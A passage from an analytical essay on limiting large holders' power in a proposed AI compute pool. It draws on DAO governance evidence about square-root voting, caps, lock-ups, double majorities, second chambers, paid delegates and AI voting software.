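votes. With 100 accounts, the holder of 10,000 tokens gets 1,000 votes. With 10,000 accounts, it gets 10,000 votes, as many as if each token carried one.

Some designers hoped that account fees would discourage this. *Concave is the New Linear* proves that they don't restore the limit. Suppose each account costs $c$ tokens in fees. The holder does best by leaving $c$ tokens in each account, so half of its tokens go on fees, and it ends up with about

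$$\frac{w}{2\sqrt{c}}$$

votes. If the fee is one token, 10,000 tokens bring 5,000 votes and 20,000 tokens bring 10,000. Doubling the fee cuts the holder's votes by about 29%, but twice the tokens still bring twice the votes.

The same problem affects any rule based only on the size of each account. If an account with 100 tokens can cast one vote, someone who splits a million tokens across 10,000 accounts can cast 10,000 votes. A fee that rose with every account a person opened could work, but somebody would have to know which accounts belonged to the same person.

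The paper also replays the ten latest completed votes, as of April 2026, at each of five DAOs. It estimates what an attacker would have had to spend, on average, to match all the votes cast:

| DAO | One vote per token | Square-root votes, if the attacker splits |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 |
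| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 |

Square-root voting would have made these attacks more than a thousand times cheaper, because it shrinks the votes of honest large holders who keep their tokens in one account, while an attacker can avoid this by splitting tokens across many accounts. At Uniswap, the same $74,900 in a single account would have bought only 1/259 of the votes needed. The estimates assume that only the attacker splits tokens and that no extra voters turn up to stop the attack. If the honest large holders split theirs too, an attack would cost far more, but square-root voting would no longer limit anyone.

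In the five-holder example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest holder owns 600 of 1,000 tokens and decides every outcome when votes are proportional to stakes. When votes are proportional to the square root of stakes, it has 40% of the votes, and its power index falls from 1 to 0.75. If it splits its tokens between two accounts of 300, the index rises to 0.875. Splitting them among three accounts of 200 would give it a majority again.

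### When the members are known

Square-root voting can limit large holders if each voter has only one account. Some systems try to ensure this with eye scans or by checking who knows whom. These checks reduce privacy and exclude people who can't or won't enrol from voting, and an attacker may still be able to buy other people's credentials. According to *Concave is the New Linear*, the checks stop an attack only if the credentials cost more than the attacker expects to gain.

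A treaty body largely avoids this problem, since a country can't register as several members. But square-root voting may not help the small members it is meant to help. In the four-state pool, it would give A about 33% of the votes, B 28%, C 23% and D 16%. When votes follow money, D has a smaller share, but B and C have exactly half the votes between them and sometimes need D to win. With square-root votes, B and C have 51%, so any two of A, B and C can pass a decision by simple majority, and D's vote never matters.

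State A could also pay half of its €2 billion through an ally that always voted with it. Together they would have 41% of the votes, compared with 33% if A paid the full amount itself.

Companies can split much more easily than states, by setting up subsidiaries, so a pool that admitted companies would need to treat all those under common control as one member. Applicants would have to disclose their ultimate owners, who lent them the money for their stake, and any agreement about how to vote. The pool would also need an auditor to check these statements, a right to refuse sales of stakes, and a penalty, such as loss of votes, for hiding a link. It would have to look for control at ownership levels below 50% too, because a 30% shareholder can control a company if the other shares are widely spread.

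Limits on large holders are harder to apply to their allies than to their subsidiaries. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is a well-known large holder at Uniswap. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) finds that delegates affiliated with the firm receive about 2,700 to 3,500 times as many votes as other delegates. The firm may be trying to stay out of everyday decisions by choosing delegates who can vote as they like. Still, a limit on the firm's own account wouldn't cover votes it had delegated to affiliates, and outsiders can't easily tell whether those affiliates vote independently.

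### Caps and lock-ups

A cap, such as Intelsat's 40% limit, stops any member from casting more than a fixed share of the votes. Anonymous holders can evade it by splitting their stake across several accounts.

In the four-state pool, a 30% cap would bring A down to B's level. With 30, 30, 20 and 10 votes, any two of A, B and C could win, and D would again have no power. A would also have less reason to pay, because it could cut its contribution from €2 billion to about €1.3 billion and still own 30% of the pool. That would leave a gap of €700 million. A cap is more useful where one member would otherwise have a majority. If MacAskill's plan limited the United States to 40% of the votes, the United States would need at least one other country's support for ordinary decisions.

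Curve, a DAO that runs a market for exchanging cryptocurrencies, gives holders more votes if they lock up their tokens for longer. A token locked for four years counts four times as much as one locked for a year. This favours people who will have to live with the result.

*Designing a Token Economy* (2026) reports that votes are more evenly spread at Curve than at Uniswap, where each token carries one vote. The Gini coefficient is 0.84 at Curve and 0.996 at Uniswap, and a majority takes 23 holders at Curve and 11 at Uniswap. The two projects differ in many other ways, so Curve's lock-up may not be the reason. Convex, the intermediary that collects Curve tokens, has 53% of Curve's votes. If the study had counted Convex as a single holder with that share, Convex alone would have had a majority.

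*Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model* (2023) explains that people who want a say in how Convex votes lock up Convex's own token for at most 16 weeks. A rule meant to favour holders who commit for four years has therefore given a majority to Convex, an intermediary whose voters commit for far less time.

In a compute pool, lock-ups would suit contributed chips best. If only chips committed for three years earned votes, developers couldn't rent chips just for one decision. The pool would have to forbid members from selling their claims during those three years. Some owners would probably contribute fewer chips, because they couldn't take them back if their own needs changed.

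### Double majorities

A double majority lets small members stop a large one without taking away its votes. The Global Environment Facility, for example, can require both a majority of countries and a majority of contributions. *Concave is the New Linear* similarly suggests that DAOs require a proposal to win both a square-root vote and an ordinary token vote. An attacker who split its tokens among many accounts could win the first vote cheaply but would still need enough tokens to win the second. A DAO could also require yes votes from a minimum number of verified people.

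A proposal that needs more majorities can fail in more ways. Some changes to Cardano need the approval of its delegates, a committee, and the operators of "stake pools", who run the network's computers. In September 2026 one proposal combined a cut in the minimum fee that pools charge with higher memory limits for software. The delegates and the committee supported it, but it expired with the support of 34.5% of pool stake, short of the required 51%, according to DRepTalk's *Cerkoryn submits the 75 ada minimum pool fee cut on its own*.

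The pools had an interest in their own fees, although some may not have voted. About five days later, a supporter resubmitted the fee cut without the memory limits, as a type of change that pools don't vote on. A member of an AI pool could do the same to avoid one of two required majorities, so the rules need to specify which majorities each kind of decision requires. Otherwise, members who expect to lose a vote will dispute which majorities it needs.

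### A second chamber

Optimism, a network that makes Ethereum transactions cheaper, had a Token House for token holders and their delegates. It created a second chamber, the Citizens' House, which chose members by reputation and gave each person one vote, regardless of wealth. The Optimism Foundation's *The Future of Optimism Governance* argued that token holders were only one of many groups affected and shouldn't always decide alone.

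Optimism later divided the Citizens' House into three groups: the blockchains that use its software, the apps that run on them, and individual users (Optimism, *Governance in Season 8*). The two houses could veto upgrades to the software. In six such votes recorded by Agora, which runs the voting website, opposition ranged from 0.3% to 3.6%, while a veto needed 17%. Opposition may have been low because the upgrades were uncontroversial or because few people were paying attention.

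By January 2026 the Optimism Foundation had concluded that letting the community hand out money worked badly. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) proposed that a company, OP Labs, do most of the work while voters kept the right to veto some of its spending. In June the Foundation paused the Citizens' House "for the indefinite future". Its *Governance Update #12* gives low and falling participation as one reason, and suggests that members may have needed a vote less because they could now choose more freely whether to adopt an upgrade.

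The matching change to Optimism's rulebook needed only 51% support in the Token House, according to the Optimism Foundation, and it passed with 99%. The rules didn't require the Citizens' House to agree. Token holders had earlier dissolved another safeguard, the Anticapture Commission, by 53 million votes to fewer than 10,000. The commission's 26 members had examined six upgrade votes for signs of capture, according to L2BEAT's *Governance Review 55*.

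At ENS, which registers names for blockchain accounts, a security council could veto token holders' decisions until 24 July 2026. The holders rejected avsa.eth's proposal to extend that power for two years, *Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*. Messias and Ide found in 2025 that a single delegate controlled half of the delegated votes, so the veto could have mattered a good deal.

Large holders didn't necessarily remove these checks to help themselves, and the Citizens' House seems to have been losing voters. But a second chamber is a weak limit on large holders if they can vote to close it. An AI pool's treaty could require a chamber's own consent before it can be suspended. The second chamber would also need members with a strong reason to vote, such as universities that depend on the pool for machine hours.

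Like Bittensor's token holders, both of Optimism's houses lacked direct control over the software for at least part of their history. In *Petition*, getty.gfxlabs.eth complained that neither house could carry out a change itself and that both relied on the Foundation even to create proposals.

### Votes without the interested party

A pool can also bar a large member from voting only on decisions in which that member has a private interest, as in the failed buyout of TaskUs. Suppose the four-state pool is considering a contract with one of A's companies, so A can't vote. B has 30 of the remaining 60 votes, C has 20 and D has 10. Nothing can pass without B. If one of B's companies wanted the same contract, B might block a good offer from A's company, so the pool would have to exclude B as well.

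This limit should put off fewer contributors than a cap would. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a private interest. A contract with a member's own company clearly does, but a vote to delay a new AI model is much harder to judge, because the model's maker loses from the delay and rival developers may gain. Excluding all of them could leave no voters who understand the model.

The founders could apply the rule automatically to contracts, cheap machine time and safety decisions about a member's own model. An independent arbitrator could settle other cases within a few days. A large contributor might still worry that the others would use the rule to treat its companies unfairly, so it would probably want a right of appeal before joining.

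### Getting small holders to vote

Limits on large holders do less good if small holders don't vote. Delegation is the usual remedy, and it doesn't always concentrate votes. Messias and Ide find that eight or fewer accounts hold half of all tokens at Uniswap, though some of those accounts may belong to Uniswap itself and never vote. It takes 16 delegates to reach half of the delegated votes. At Compound, delegated votes are more concentrated than tokens, since it takes 19 accounts to reach half of the tokens but only 13 delegates to reach half of the delegated votes.

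Delegates can lose interest too. Cardano doesn't pay its delegates, and *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* warns that this leaves the work to people with some other reason to do it, such as employees and large holders. According to DRepTalk, only 271 delegates voted in the two months to mid-September 2026, the lowest two-month count in over four months.

One response is to leave inactive delegates out of the count. Cardano does this after about 100 days without a vote. In June 2026 Optimism recalculated an election's quorum to exclude large delegates who had never voted, according to L2BEAT's *Governance Review 97*. This can help a body keep making decisions, but a lower quorum also makes it easier for a small group to win. *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the DAO Abracadabra cut its quorum from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about $26,000.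 A disputed proposal to close the project then passed on its second attempt.

Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, pays its delegates to vote. Arbitrum OpCo's *RAD Bi-annual Transparency Report* (2026) shows that they earned $144,500 for votes on 16 proposals between November 2025 and May 2026, or about $9,000 per proposal. Managing the programme cost another $30,400. In July 2026 the 35 enrolled delegates cast 67% of the votes they could have cast, according to *Rewarding Active Delegates* (2026). That turnout is good, but delegates who enrol may already be keener to vote than most.

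It is less clear that the payments lead to careful votes. Delegates published their reasons on time for only 60% of the votes they cast that July, and missing the deadline reduced their payment by only a tenth. To qualify, a delegate needs at least 200,000 tokens' worth of votes, so the payments go to people who already have some influence. *Rewarding Informed Voting in PoS Governance* (2026) describes another difficulty, which is that each delegate must do the work of studying a proposal but shares a limited budget with the others. A compute pool might do better to pay for one independent analysis and send it to every member.

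### Software that votes

Software could reduce the cost of an informed vote. In the earlier contractor example, cutting the cost from €20,000 to €200 would lower the break-even stake only tenfold, from about 0.9% to 0.09%, because a holder's expected gain grows with the square of its stake. A holder of 0.01% would still abstain unless the cost fell to €2.50.

At that price, most holders would have to let the software do nearly everything. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) reports that software agents on the UOMI Network already vote for token holders according to preset rules. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) found that when some voters were absent from bodies that vote repeatedly, influence became less equal and some people went longer without a result they liked. Software stand-ins usually brought the results close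 to those with full turnout. In practice, this would depend on how accurately the software represented what the absent voters wanted.

In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs and found that its choices closely matched the real results. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) takes this as a sign that language models can already approximate the median voter. The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the AI received information about how the voting had gone and how the token's price had moved in the days around the vote. Many DAO proposals also pass by huge margins, so a program that always voted yes might do well on the same test.

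The AI in that study also looked for what would best help the DAO grow, rather than following a particular holder's instructions. If it mostly agrees with the token-weighted result, giving it the small holders' votes would raise turnout but do little to restrain the large holders. A small holder who disagrees with the large ones needs software that will vote against them.

When many people use the same model, they may share its mistakes. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's Gemini the policy preferences of 6,022 people from a German election survey and asked it to recommend a party to each. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD much more often than an expert-designed model did, and hardly ever recommended Die Linke or the BSW. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that AI predicted political preferences more accurately for people who were younger,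 liberal or college-educated.

Mistakes by thousands of independent voters partly cancel out, but voters who all use the same model share its mistakes. If half the members of a compute pool let one company's model vote for them, that company could have more influence than the largest holder. Members could reduce this risk by using several models from different suppliers and checking some of the votes themselves.

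Software can also help without voting. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* mentions systems that flag proposals whose code doesn't match the description. An automatic warning about any large payment might have alerted Synthetify's members before the attacker took their money.

The costs in the last column assume that the pool has met the condition beside them:

| Limit | Failure it addresses | Condition it needs | Cost in deadlock or lost contributors |
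|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root votes | A few large holders outvote everyone else | Verified identities, with linked companies counted as one | Large contributors may pay less or stay out |
| Cap on votes | One member has a majority | Verified identities, with linked companies counted as one | Members gain no votes by paying more than the cap |
| Votes only for locked-up stakes | Someone buys or rents votes for one decision | No intermediaries that offer a shorter commitment | Owners who can't commit for years stay out |
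| Double majority | Large payers outvote small members, or the reverse | Clear rules on which decisions need both majorities | Either side can block a decision, even an urgent one |
| Second chamber | Decisions ignore people who pay nothing | Members with a reason to attend, and a veto over the chamber's own closure | Deadlock when the chambers disagree |
| No vote for the interested party | A member votes itself a favour | Disclosure and an independent arbitrator | The next-largest member may gain a veto |
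| Delegation | Small holders don't vote | Active delegates whom holders can easily replace | Decisions stall if large delegates are absent |
| Paid delegates | Delegates don't vote | A budget and some check on the quality of their work | Little deadlock, but contributors bear the expense |
| Voting software | An informed vote costs small holders too much | Several independent models that follow each holder's instructions | Little deadlock, but members may distrust a rival's model |
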